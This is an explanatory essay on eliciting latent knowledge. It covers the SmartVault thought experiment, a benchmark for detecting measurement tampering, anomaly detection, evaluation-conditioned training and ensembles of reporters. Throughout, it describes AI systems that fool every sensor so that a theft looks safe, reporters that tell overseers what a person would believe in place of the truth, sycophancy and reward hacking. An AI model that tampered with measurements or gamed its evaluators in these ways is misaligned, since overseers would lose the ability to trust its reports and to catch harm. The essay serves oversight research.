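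Even when a theft has fooled every camera, an inspection can correct the label, because the inspector can pick up the stone, weigh it and test its hardness. But he can do this only after the AI has carried out its plan, so the designers could not safely collect labels this way for plans that might do serious harm. He may also inspect the stone before the theft and so miss it. And if the AI could replace him or forge his report, as Christiano and colleagues feared, training on the labels would again favour the reporter that imitates human judgement.

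An expert may have the same information as the ordinary observer but understand it better. For example, a camera engineer might recognise a line in the list of actions as an attack. Training on the engineer's labels penalises a reporter that simulates someone without that expertise, but not one that simulates the engineer, since it would give the same labels.

Christiano and colleagues advise withholding some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, which makes it harder for a human simulator to estimate what its human would notice. If the predictor has learned about the evaluators' instruments and seen their past judgements, the reporter may be able to reuse that knowledge, but it has less to reuse when some evaluators use instruments the predictor has never encountered.

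Uncertainty of this kind could make even a simulator useful. Suppose the reporter states a probability *r* that the diamond is gone, and the designers train it with the usual logarithmic loss. If a thief has taken the diamond and the evaluators have a probability *q* of noticing, the expected loss is

−*q* log *r* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*),

which is lowest when *r* = *q*. A simulator that gives the evaluators a 30 per cent chance of noticing will report a 30 per cent chance that the diamond is gone. The translator would put the chance near 100 per cent. But if the owner rejects every plan with a reported risk above 1 per cent, either reporter will stop the theft.

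This works only while *q* stays above the owner's threshold. The reporter still trains on the evaluators' labels, even if the predictor doesn't, and with enough labels it can learn what the evaluators usually miss. For an attack that leaves no trace on any instrument people might plausibly own, *q* would be close to zero and the simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

AI assistants could also help labellers understand evidence, so that people could label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor may learn some things with much less computation than it would take to teach them to people, even with AI help. A reporter that simulated the best-informed labeller the designers could produce would then fit the labels but still miss attacks that used the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

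### A benchmark for sensors that are all wrong at once

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test of whether a model's internal activations reveal that someone has fooled every sensor. The test came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one of its four datasets is based on the SmartVault.

Each example has an input, several yes-or-no measurements *m*₁, …, *m*_k, and a correct answer *y* that indicates whether the desired outcome occurred. In a trusted set of easy examples, every measurement matches *y*. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes wrong. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The training methods can use the measurements but cannot use *y* on the untrusted set.

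| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs built from 29 simple kinds of action |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Stories in simple language from a narrower set of prompts |
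| Text properties | A text meets the last in a list of conditions | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Texts paired with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test | Programs of four lines or fewer |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other code has changed the functions that report shine and print the contents, so all three measurements are positive. In the function correctness dataset, a program that is supposed to add two numbers returns twice the first one, but it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

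Here, the stronger simulator is exactly a reporter that predicts whether every measurement will be positive. It is right on all the trusted examples, but it treats fake positives the same as real ones. Roger and colleagues grade each method by its AUROC at telling real positives from fake ones, so a simulator that predicted the measurements perfectly would score 0.5.

### Methods that use the structure of tampering

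The researchers first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements. The models had between 350 million and about 7 billion parameters. They predicted the measurements with AUROCs above 0.9 for the vault and the stories, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the other two datasets. The researchers then tried several ways to get the correct answer from each model:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples, where the measurements agree, from untrusted examples where they disagree.
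- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that fake ones will look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that best reflects whether every measurement is positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether every measurement is positive, but leaves untrusted positives out of that part of the training.

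Concept erasure tries to remove the simulator's answer directly. If *e* is an activation vector and *n* is the unit vector pointing from the average untrusted negative to the average untrusted positive, the method replaces *e* with *e* − (*e* · *n*)*n*. A linear probe can then no longer tell from the activations whether every measurement is positive. If the probe can still predict the trusted labels, it must be using something else, which the researchers hope is the truth.

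The first method relies on the traces that unsuccessful tampering leaves. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict, whereas an honest plan that goes wrong will usually show a bad result on both. The designers can therefore collect examples of half-successful tampering without knowing the truth about any fully successful case, and hope that a probe trained on these examples will also recognise fully successful tampering.

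On the vault dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The scores were similar on programs that used kinds of action missing from the training data, so the methods had not just memorised particular tricks. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method comes close to a probe trained on the correct answers, but in another that four methods almost match it.

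They also tried setting a threshold without using any correct answers. They assumed that the scores of the positives came from two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives, and chose a threshold intended to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. The two best probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and a probe trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real positives. On text properties, the probe for evidence of tampering again beat the simple baselines, but by a smaller margin than the researchers wanted. On function correctness, no method beat simply fine-tuning the model on the data. Neither of the last two datasets contains strong traces of failed tampering. For example, a program that passes some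 tests and fails others may have an ordinary bug.

### What the benchmark's data leave undecided

None of these methods has a labelled fake positive to learn from, so none has data that count against the stronger simulator. This is easiest to see for exclusion fine-tuning. Let *t*_i be 1 if someone has tampered with measurement *i*, and suppose that a measurement is positive if the outcome occurred or if someone tampered with it. The simulator then computes

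*y* or (*t*₁ and *t*₂ and *t*₃),

while the translator computes *y*. They differ only on fake positives. Ordinary training on the untrusted set would penalize the translator for every fake positive, because the measurements call it a success. Exclusion fine-tuning removes that penalty, but both reporters fit what remains.

The method depends on training not building an unnecessary connection. Roger and colleagues give an example where this would fail, in which the network first predicts each measurement and then checks whether they are all positive. They also doubt that their explanation accounts for the method's success on the vault, since a version without the rest of the procedure scored 0.90.

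A probe trained on conflicting measurements is similarly ambiguous. It could learn to detect tampering, or just to predict whether the measurements will conflict. A probe that only predicts conflict would miss a theft that was certain to fool every sensor, but it might still do well on the benchmark if the language model assigns some chance to the tampering failing. The score of 0.93 therefore shows that the probe found a useful warning sign, but not that it would detect a theft that was sure to succeed.

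Roger and colleagues could have supplied some labelled fakes by holding back another measurement, such as a person's judgement. They did not, because they wanted methods that work even when the extra measurement can also be fooled. They expect tampering to be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge, but call this view speculative. Some kinds of tampering may leave no traces even when they fail. A trace can also give a false alarm, for instance when an outside thief tries to hack the cameras and the AI stops him.

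The benchmark is also easier than the real problem in some ways. The vault programs come from templates, and replacing the ordinary words in their code with random letters barely changed the results, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which methods to feature. Also, no AI was trying to evade the detectors.

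If such methods worked, they could still help a great deal. Roger and colleagues suggest measuring every short-term result that people care about in several ways, and training the AI not to tamper with the measurements. For a power station, the results might include whether it generates electricity or merely buys it. The approach would not help with outcomes that take years to appear, or with work such as alignment research, where people may be unable to judge the intermediate steps.

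Later research has looked for unusual processing inside a model without asking what the true answer is. Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a vector *x*, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* to Alice's easy questions. They then scored new examples by their distance from that distribution,

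√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

A large distance means the answer may be unreliable. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, although it had seen neither, so it could not succeed just by flagging every hard question. This matters for the vault, where a new but honest plan would also look unfamiliar.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a much wider range of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think the methods may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

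### Training under several kinds of evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a different approach to imperfect evaluators by describing, in each training prompt, the evaluator who will judge the answer. After training, the designers describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts and ask for the answer that evaluator would reward. Eliciting latent knowledge is part of the motivation, but the experiments test political bias and sycophancy.

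In the political experiment, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write responses from four points of view: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,150 pairs of opposing prompts. One version of the model was trained with the correct description of each response's viewpoint, another with shuffled descriptions, and a third with none. At test time, they described an unbiased evaluator, which had not appeared in training.

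On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, the model trained with correct descriptions treated both sides even-handedly 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent with shuffled descriptions and 49.8 per cent with none. It also refused less often. The original Llama model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, though it refused more often than the others. The method therefore reduced the harm done by biased data but did not restore the model's original even-handedness. Another Claude model graded the responses, and the researchers caution that it may have favoured writing from a related model.

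The sycophancy experiment is closer to the problem of training a reporter. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether the answer is correct. Half the users' answers are wrong. The evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, is the reward for accepting a wrong answer, while rejecting one always earns 1. The prompt gives the suggestibility as a percentage of its maximum.

| Suggestibility *s* | Percentage in the prompt | Reward for rejecting a wrong answer | Reward for accepting it | Used in training? |
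|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with *s* drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. They then tested it with suggestibility set to 0 per cent. They repeated each kind of training nine times from different random starting points.

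| Training | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures are consistent only if the first column counts all problems, so the original model was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Results for correct descriptions varied widely across the nine runs, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 19.3 percentage points. Six runs learned to follow the description closely, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

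The comparison also favours the method because training gives the other versions little incentive to abandon the sycophancy they started with. The average of *s* over the training range is exactly 1, so a model without information about the evaluator's suggestibility earns the same average reward whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer. The result shows that the model can use the descriptions, but a harder test would give the other versions some incentive to change.

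### Truth or a better-informed evaluator

The final step in the sycophancy experiment, from a suggestibility of 33 per cent to 0 per cent, is smaller than it first appears, because the model has to continue behaviour that training has already rewarded. Rejecting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it whenever *s* is below 1, so training rewards the truth over half its range. The researchers also tested the model during training at a suggestibility of about 17 per cent, outside the training range, and used the results to choose which version to keep. The designers of a reporter could not run such a check on questions whose answers they don't know.

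Suggestibility affects what an evaluator rewards but not what he knows. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the experiment involves no fact available to the model that the evaluator could not find out. Political even-handedness doesn't involve a hidden fact either.

In the SmartVault, the designers might describe evaluators who see one, two or three cameras and train the reporter to give the answer each would give. This penalizes a simulator that always imitates the same observer, but rewards one that can imitate whichever evaluator the prompt describes. The designers would then ask the reporter to answer as someone who knows exactly what is in the vault. If the reporter interprets this description literally, it has to find the diamond in the predictor's model of the world, as a direct translator would. If it instead simulates someone with a few more cameras, it will miss any theft that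 none of those cameras reveals. The training examples fit both interpretations, since none comes from an evaluator who knows everything.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a version of this objection, in which a model uses the description only to identify which real evaluation process it is facing, and discounts descriptions of evaluators that don't exist. The paper argues that a model will probably take a description at least partly at face value, because it has reason to use any information that reduces its uncertainty about how people will judge it, though the researchers remain unsure about this. They also accept that the descriptions will be imperfect, but think it is easier to describe how people give feedback than to give feedback that reflects exactly what they want.

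Experimenters could run a more direct test with the vault programs from the measurement-tampering benchmark. They could train a model to answer as evaluators who check only the diamond's shine, or its shine and hardness, and then ask it to answer as someone who can look inside the list. If the model had learned only to simulate evaluators with more measurements, it would answer that the diamond was still there on programs where all three measurements are wrong.

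## Augmented data, matched pairs and cases where reporters disagree

Inspecting the vault or staging a theft takes a lot of work and gives the designers only one correct label each time. The designers may be able to make more use of the cases they have already labelled. They can alter the footage of a case, pair the case with another that looks the same, or train several reporters and concentrate on the cases where their answers differ.

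### The same theft with a worse view

Data augmentation makes new training examples by altering old ones. For instance, the designers of an image classifier might crop a photograph of a cat and keep the label "cat".

Suppose a thief walks into the vault and takes the diamond in full view of the camera. A labeller watches the recording and writes "no". The designers then make a copy with a black rectangle over the pedestal and keep the label, which is still correct because the labeller saw the theft on the clear recording. Someone who saw only the copy would see a man walk in and out, and might well think the diamond was safe. A simulator of that person would get the copy wrong. Blurring the picture or switching to a worse camera angle could have the same effect.

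The rectangle has to cover both the earlier and the later footage, because the predictor receives only the earlier footage and the list of actions. If the earlier footage were clear, the predictor would forecast a clear view of the theft, and the simulator would detect the theft from that forecast.

The predictor must also still be able to infer that the diamond is gone, for example because the actions include a command that unlocks the diamond's case just as the man reaches it. If the rectangle hides the only evidence, the predictor can't detect the theft, so a translator can't report it. Enough examples like that could train the reporter to answer "no" whenever something blocks the view.

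The Alignment Research Center received 197 entries to its contest for solutions, and some proposed randomly removing parts of the input. A simulator would then have to guess whether the missing part contained a clue that showed the labeller what was happening. The Center replied that a modified simulator could predict what the labeller saw, on the assumption that the labeller was confident enough to answer. In the vault, it would infer from the command that unlocks the case that the clear recording showed a theft, and answer "no", as the labeller would have. After training, it would still fail to report a theft hidden by a faked image, because a person with a clear view of the fake would believe it.

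Guessing what a hidden part of the picture showed can be harder than seeing the whole picture. But the Center points out that any predictor working from incomplete footage has the same difficulty, so this doesn't obviously put the simulator at a disadvantage.

### The same footage with a different event

The designers can also make a matched pair of cases in which the footage is the same but the events differ. In the safe case, the diamond stays on its pedestal. In the replay case, a trusted operator commands the camera to replay the safe case's footage while an accomplice carries the diamond away. The accomplice, who is holding the diamond, provides the correct label for the replay case.

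A reporter that uses only the footage must answer both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. It can limit the damage by stating a probability *r* that the diamond has gone. Its total loss on the pair is then

−log₂ *r* − log₂(1 − *r*),

which is lowest at *r* = 1/2, where it equals 2 bits. A translator that reads the theft from the predictor's state loses almost nothing. About 4,500 pairs would therefore cancel the 9,000-bit advantage that Christiano gave the simulator in his illustration, if the simulator used only the footage.

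However, the two cases can't match in every respect. If the earlier footage and the actions were also the same, the predictor would receive the same input and be in the same state both times, so even a translator would have to give the same answer. The cases must differ in something the predictor receives, here the replay command, and the predictor must model the command's effect. But the labeller can also see the list of actions, so the pair counts against a simulator of someone who watches only the footage or overlooks the command, but not against a simulator of someone who reads the list and understands it.

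Some entrants to the contest proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers, which requires no labels. They reasoned that a translator can distinguish between events that look the same. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could also vary its answers, by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among events consistent with the footage.

A matched pair needs correct labels, so whoever labels it has to know how the two cases differ. If the labellers don't notice that the diamond has gone, they will write "yes" for both cases, and training on the pair will reward a reporter for failing to tell them apart.

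A computer simulation of the vault could supply unlimited correctly labelled pairs, because its designers would know where every object was. The Center's main doubt about this approach is that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, so a predictor trained only on them would do worse than one trained on the real world. If the predictor trained on both, the reporter might translate honestly in the simulations but not in the real vault. Machine learning might one day produce better simulators, but the designers would then have to find out what information those simulators held.

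Nearly matching pairs of cases may be useful even when one case has no label. Christiano and colleagues imagine two cases with almost the same actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, people have reason to suspect it is a human simulator. Their counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. They suspect some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. But they also think some check might make cheating require much more computation than translating honestly.

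Another entry to the contest would penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed. In the earlier example of the rising screen, a simulator's answers do this when the screen becomes too fast for the camera to catch. The Center objects that a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor described the vault in sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a small change.

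### Removing a cue that people can name

Machine-learning researchers have long dealt with models that rely on the wrong feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, mention a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients. The drain is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the designers want the model to detect. The professor's opinion that misled Canavan and colleagues' probes was also a spurious cue.

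*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines methods for finding and removing such cues when data are scarce. It uses a common name for the problem, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to his questioners' unconscious movements. Hans failed in trials where the questioner did not know the answer. Those trials worked like separating examples, because someone else could check the sum.

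Counterfactually augmented data removes a cue by editing examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced the method in 2019 in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked people to change a film review just enough to reverse its verdict. The original and edited reviews have opposite labels but share most of their words, so a model cannot label both correctly by relying on those shared words. The editors have to know which words express the verdict, and some counterfactual methods need more expertise. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) mentions earlier tests of language models that relied on human experts for their counterfactual examples.

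*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses a number called the spurious ratio to describe how closely a wrong rule matches the right one. The ratio is 1 if the two rules always agree on the data, 0 if they always disagree, and 0.5 if the wrong rule gives no information about the right one. The table applies the ratio to a simulator of an ordinary observer who misses every hidden theft.

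| Correctly labelled data | Cases where the simulator is right | Spurious ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 obvious cases | 10,000 | 1 |
| The same, plus 1,000 hidden thefts | 10,000 of 11,000 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 matched pairs | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hidden thefts | 0 | 0 |

With matched pairs, the reporter cannot predict the label from the observer's opinion. If it were trained only on hidden thefts, it could fit all the labels by saying the opposite of what the observer believed.

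*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) measures reliance on a cue in a way that allows for this kind of reversal. It studies preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, and adds selected pairs that count as ties. If two answers are equally good but only one has the cue, a model that prefers either of them must be using something other than quality. The paper squares the part of the model's preference that comes from the cue, so avoiding the cue counts as reliance as much as favouring it does. It also tests the model on data where the correlations from training are reversed, and checks how much accuracy the method loses on the original kind of data.

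All these methods deal with cues that people can recognise, and some require the designers to name the cue in advance. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) compares methods on data where the designers already know the cue, which is race in a set of tweets, and race, gender or religion in sets of online comments. Two of the established methods use this information both to train the classifier and to choose the best version of it.

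The labeller's judgement is harder to remove because the designers can't vary it while keeping the label the same. They can photograph a cow in a desert, and the correct label is still "cow". But if they alter the vault's footage and ask the labeller to look again, any change in what he believes will change the label, so his beliefs will match his labels however many examples the designers alter.

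The designers can partly solve the problem by treating one person's judgement as a known cue. They could show an observer the footage with the rectangle, record his guesses, and choose the training cases so that half his guesses are right. A reporter could then no longer do well by simulating him, but it could still do well by simulating the labeller who had the clear view, because the designers use that labeller's judgement as the correct answer.

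### Labelling the cases where reporters disagree

Designers may not need to name the cue if they can train several models that rely on different features and choose between them. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model could fit the labels by recognising either the animal or the background, and a single photograph of a cow in a desert would show which it had learned.

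Their method trains a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled photographs, but the training also encourages the heads to differ on unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the model. The designers then look for photographs with a high total disagreement,

Σ |*f*_i(*x*) − *f*_j(*x*)|,

where *f*_i(*x*) is the answer that head *i* gives for photograph *x*, and the sum runs over all pairs of heads. They obtain labels for the few photographs with the highest totals and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

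Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between each pair of heads, which is zero when the two heads' answers are statistically independent. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same features.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background is a misleading cue to the kind of bird. It improved accuracy by over 15 per cent on the group of photographs where the model did worst. They also tested cases where the cue predicted every training label, as the human simulator does in the baseline. In those cases, their method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

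This could save the SmartVault's designers a great deal of work. Suppose one head is a direct translator, the other is a human simulator, and one plan in 1,000 hides a theft. If the designers inspect the vault after 16 plans chosen at random, the chance that any of them hides a theft is only about 1.6 per cent. If they instead choose 16 plans on which the heads disagree, every one will hide a theft. (As with any inspection, this is practical only where a theft would do little harm.)

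The inspections are essential, however. People can recognise a cow in a desert, so they could settle that disagreement by looking. But someone who labelled the 16 plans from the footage would agree with the simulator every time, so the designers would keep the simulator and discard the translator.

Training might also fail to produce this pair of heads. The table shows the four possible combinations of their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

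| What happens | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked image | No | Yes |
| It stays, but a faked image shows an empty pedestal | Yes | No |

The answers are independent only if

*P*(yes, yes) × *P*(no, no) = *P*(no, yes) × *P*(yes, no),

where the translator's answer comes first. A thief has little reason to make a safe diamond look stolen, so the last probability will usually be close to zero, and the equation will fail whenever the data contain both safe diamonds and visible thefts. The penalty on mutual information would then count against the pair the designers want, and might favour some other pair whose answers have less to do with each other. The designers could stage cases of the fourth kind to correct this.

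### Heeding the reporter that raises an alarm

If the designers cannot get correct labels where the reporters disagree, they have to decide which reporter to believe. Christiano and colleagues would heed any reporter that warned of tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned something like human simulation. Such a reporter would err by giving the reassuring answer a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention.

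Under this rule, only one reporter has to detect each problem. The designers can also experiment more freely with new training methods, because a change that accidentally favours the simulator affects only some of the reporters. Besides using different data, Christiano and colleagues would vary the network's design, the training algorithm and the penalties that favour simple or fast reporters. They say that without an ensemble they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

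They warn that the argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for giving frightening answers, or for being "diverse for diversity's sake". Lee and colleagues' heads are trained partly to differ, so one might report danger only because another had already reported that the diamond was safe. Such heads are useful for choosing which cases to label, but the designers shouldn't treat disagreements between the heads as warnings.

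Some contest entrants suggested instead favouring reporters that agree with the rest of the ensemble. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators. If training tends to produce a particular human simulator, many reporters in the ensemble will agree with one another because they are that simulator, and the method will favour it most.

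*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on rewarding agreement, using models with known faults. Consistency training fine-tunes a model on its own outputs, selected by methods such as checking whether its answers to different versions of a question agree. The paper compared this with fine-tuning a model on its own outputs without selection. Training on unselected outputs was enough to suppress some faults, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it. But neither method clearly affected models that relied on spurious correlations. The experiments used one model at a time instead of an ensemble, so they are only indirect evidence about reporters. The results fit the Center's objection, since a model that relies on the same cue throughout can agree with itself and still be wrong.

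Heeding every alarm means rejecting some safe plans. If 20 reporters each wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe plans, and their errors are independent, about 18 per cent of safe plans will be flagged by at least one reporter. The owner may accept this if the AI can propose plenty of other plans. But using 20 reporters gives no more protection than using one if they are all simulators with the same blind spot.

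## Why a simulator of the labelling process can fit any human-labelled dataset

Every improvement to the data described so far leaves some simulator that fits all the labels. For example, a hidden second camera counts against a reporter that imitates someone watching one camera, but not against one that imitates someone watching both. This happens because a reporter that perfectly predicts what the labellers write will fit their labels, whoever they are and whatever they can see.

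### The lowest error a reporter can have

Let *e* be the evidence available to the labelling process in a particular case, such as footage, sensor readings or an inspector's findings, and let *q* be the question. The labelling process, *L*, turns these into a label:

*a* = *L*(*e*, *q*).

*L* covers everything that affects the label, including the people and their knowledge, tools and time. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state, *z*, instead of *e*, and gives an answer, *R*(*z*, *q*). Any answer that differs from the label counts as an error in training.

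The same *z* and *q* can occur with different labels, because the predictor's state may not settle what the labellers will notice. If the reporter answers *r*, its expected error is

1 − *P*(*a* = *r* | *z*, *q*),

which is lowest when *r* is the most probable label. A reporter that always gives the most probable label computes

*S*_L(*z*, *q*) = arg max_r *P*(*L*(*e*, *q*) = *r* | *z*, *q*),

where "arg max" means the value of *r* that makes the probability largest. No reporter that reads *z* can have a lower expected error in any case, so none can have a lower average over any collection of cases. *S*_L is the human simulator in its most general form, since it predicts the output of whatever process wrote the labels.

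The direct translator, *T*, also takes *z* as input, so it can fit the labels as well as *S*_L but no better. The table covers a case where a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor has represented the swap, and the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Chance that the labeller notices the fake | Simulator's answer and expected error | Translator's answer and expected error |
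|---|---|---|
| 100% | No, 0% | No, 0% |
| 80% | No, 20% | No, 20% |
| 30% | Yes, 30% | No, 70% |
| 0% | Yes, 0% | No, 100% |

The two reporters tie in the second row even though the labeller is wrong a fifth of the time. The translator does worse only when the wrong label is more likely than the right one. With a logarithmic loss, it can do worse even when the right label is more likely. In the second row, a simulator that gives "no" a probability of 80 per cent has an average loss of 0.72 bits per case, while a translator that gives it 99.9 per cent has an average loss of about 1.99 bits, unless the designers adjust its answers for errors in the labels. If the labels are partly random, the translator could also do better by luck in a small dataset, because the proof concerns expected error.

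If the designers replace *L* with a better process, *L*′, training penalizes *S*_L wherever *L*′ gives a different label and *z* makes the difference predictable. But the proof did not depend on what *L* was, so it also applies to *L*′, and *S*_L′ has the lowest expected error on the new labels. A simulator of any labelling process the designers choose will therefore do at least as well as the translator.

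### Ever better labellers

Each time Christiano and colleagues improved the labels, a simulator of the improved labelling process could still fit them. Because a simulator of a more thorough observer can also fit the labels from attacks the operator stages, they considered ways to improve people's understanding.

AI assistants could help people propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results. Several techniques aim to make such assistants trustworthy by breaking their work into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these techniques succeed. An operator who had learned new physics with such help could stage attacks that used it and label them correctly.

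However, the predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, so teaching people everything it knows may take more resources than the designers have. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take far fewer resources than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A simulator of people taught as well as the designers' resources allow would therefore still fit the dataset.

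A more speculative method, imitative generalization, would use gradient descent to improve people's picture of the world directly. It searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. To evaluate each change, it learns how people with AI help would make predictions after adopting it. If this worked perfectly, the labellers could predict events as well as the predictor does. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could forecast the footage without knowing how to answer a question about the diamond.

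Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs a simulation of our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but given the program, they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to familiar objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it, but Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with this hope because they wanted to describe how people would know that a correspondence was right. The Alignment Research Center lists arbitrarily severe mismatches of this kind among the features that make the problem particularly hard.

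| Labelling process | Attacks it can label correctly | Attacks that a simulator of it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An observer | Those the observer happens to notice | Those the observer does not think of |
| An operator | Those that people understand | Those that use unfamiliar physics |
| People taught by AI assistants | Those that people can learn about within the budget | Those that use knowledge too costly to teach |
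| People who adopt the best-predicting model | Those they can still describe in familiar terms | Those where the model has lost the familiar terms |

### When the predictor's state reveals little about the labels

The proof holds however much information *z* contains about the labels. But whether *S*_L is dangerous depends on how it predicts them. If the labeller is an ordinary observer, *z* contains most of what the simulator needs. In a more detailed version of their setup, Christiano and colleagues have the model infer *z* from the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, and train the reporter on the inferred *z*. The model must be able to reconstruct the later footage from *z*, so a reporter can recover what the observer saw and work out what the observer would conclude.

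It is harder to simulate an inspector who uses instruments the predictor has never encountered. If *z* contains no forecast of his readings, the best way to predict his label may be to find out whether the stone is a diamond, so the reporter might learn to translate.

But the reporter can learn about the inspector from his labels. Suppose he always misses one kind of fake, and the training data contains 50 examples of it with the wrong label. If *z* distinguishes these fakes from the others, the reporter can learn to make an exception for them without any information about his instruments. If the training data contains none of these fakes, the reporter can't learn the exception from the labels, and its answers on these fakes will depend on how it generalises. Keeping information about the labellers out of the predictor therefore never lets the translator beat *S*_L, but it may make training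 more likely to find a reporter that predicts the labels from the truth.

### When the simulator is too expensive

A reporter may be too small or too slow to compute *S*_L. The translator could then be the best reporter that the designers can build, even though a better one exists in principle.

Christiano and colleagues make this comparison in a toy world, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor reasons about individual cells. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in large areas of the grid, so they reason about objects instead. One kind of object, which they call D, has five live cells and moves diagonally. If a D is at (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it to be at (5, 11) at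 step 34.

To answer a question about a D, the translator searches the predictor's possible histories of the grid for the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D. It has to store that pattern, and larger objects have larger patterns. The simulator needs only the counts that people would see and the rules they expect objects to follow. Christiano and colleagues argue that as objects get larger, these rules grow more slowly than the patterns, and the time needed to apply the rules grows more slowly than the time needed to search for the patterns. For large enough objects, the simulator could be both simpler and faster than the translator.

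The example shows that a simulator can require little computation, but not that this is typical. It also makes the translator unusually easy to define, because every object is a pattern of cells. For realistic models, Christiano and colleagues cannot say precisely what the translator should compute or why a suitable translation should exist.

The comparison could favour honest translation if imitating people's reasoning took a lot of computation but the predictor had already done the work, as in the example of the encrypted orders. Honest translation might not need to be the best strategy overall. Christiano and colleagues would be happy with a training task in which translation was a useful step, because the best reporter would then contain a translator. They think finding such a task would solve the hardest part of the problem.

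### When the labellers can handle every case

Suppose some feasible labelling process, *K*, would give the right answer in every case the owner will ever face. A reporter that simulated *K* would then be as good as a direct translator, because the two would agree in all those cases. The argument matters only if some cases that arise in practice are too hard for every feasible labelling process.

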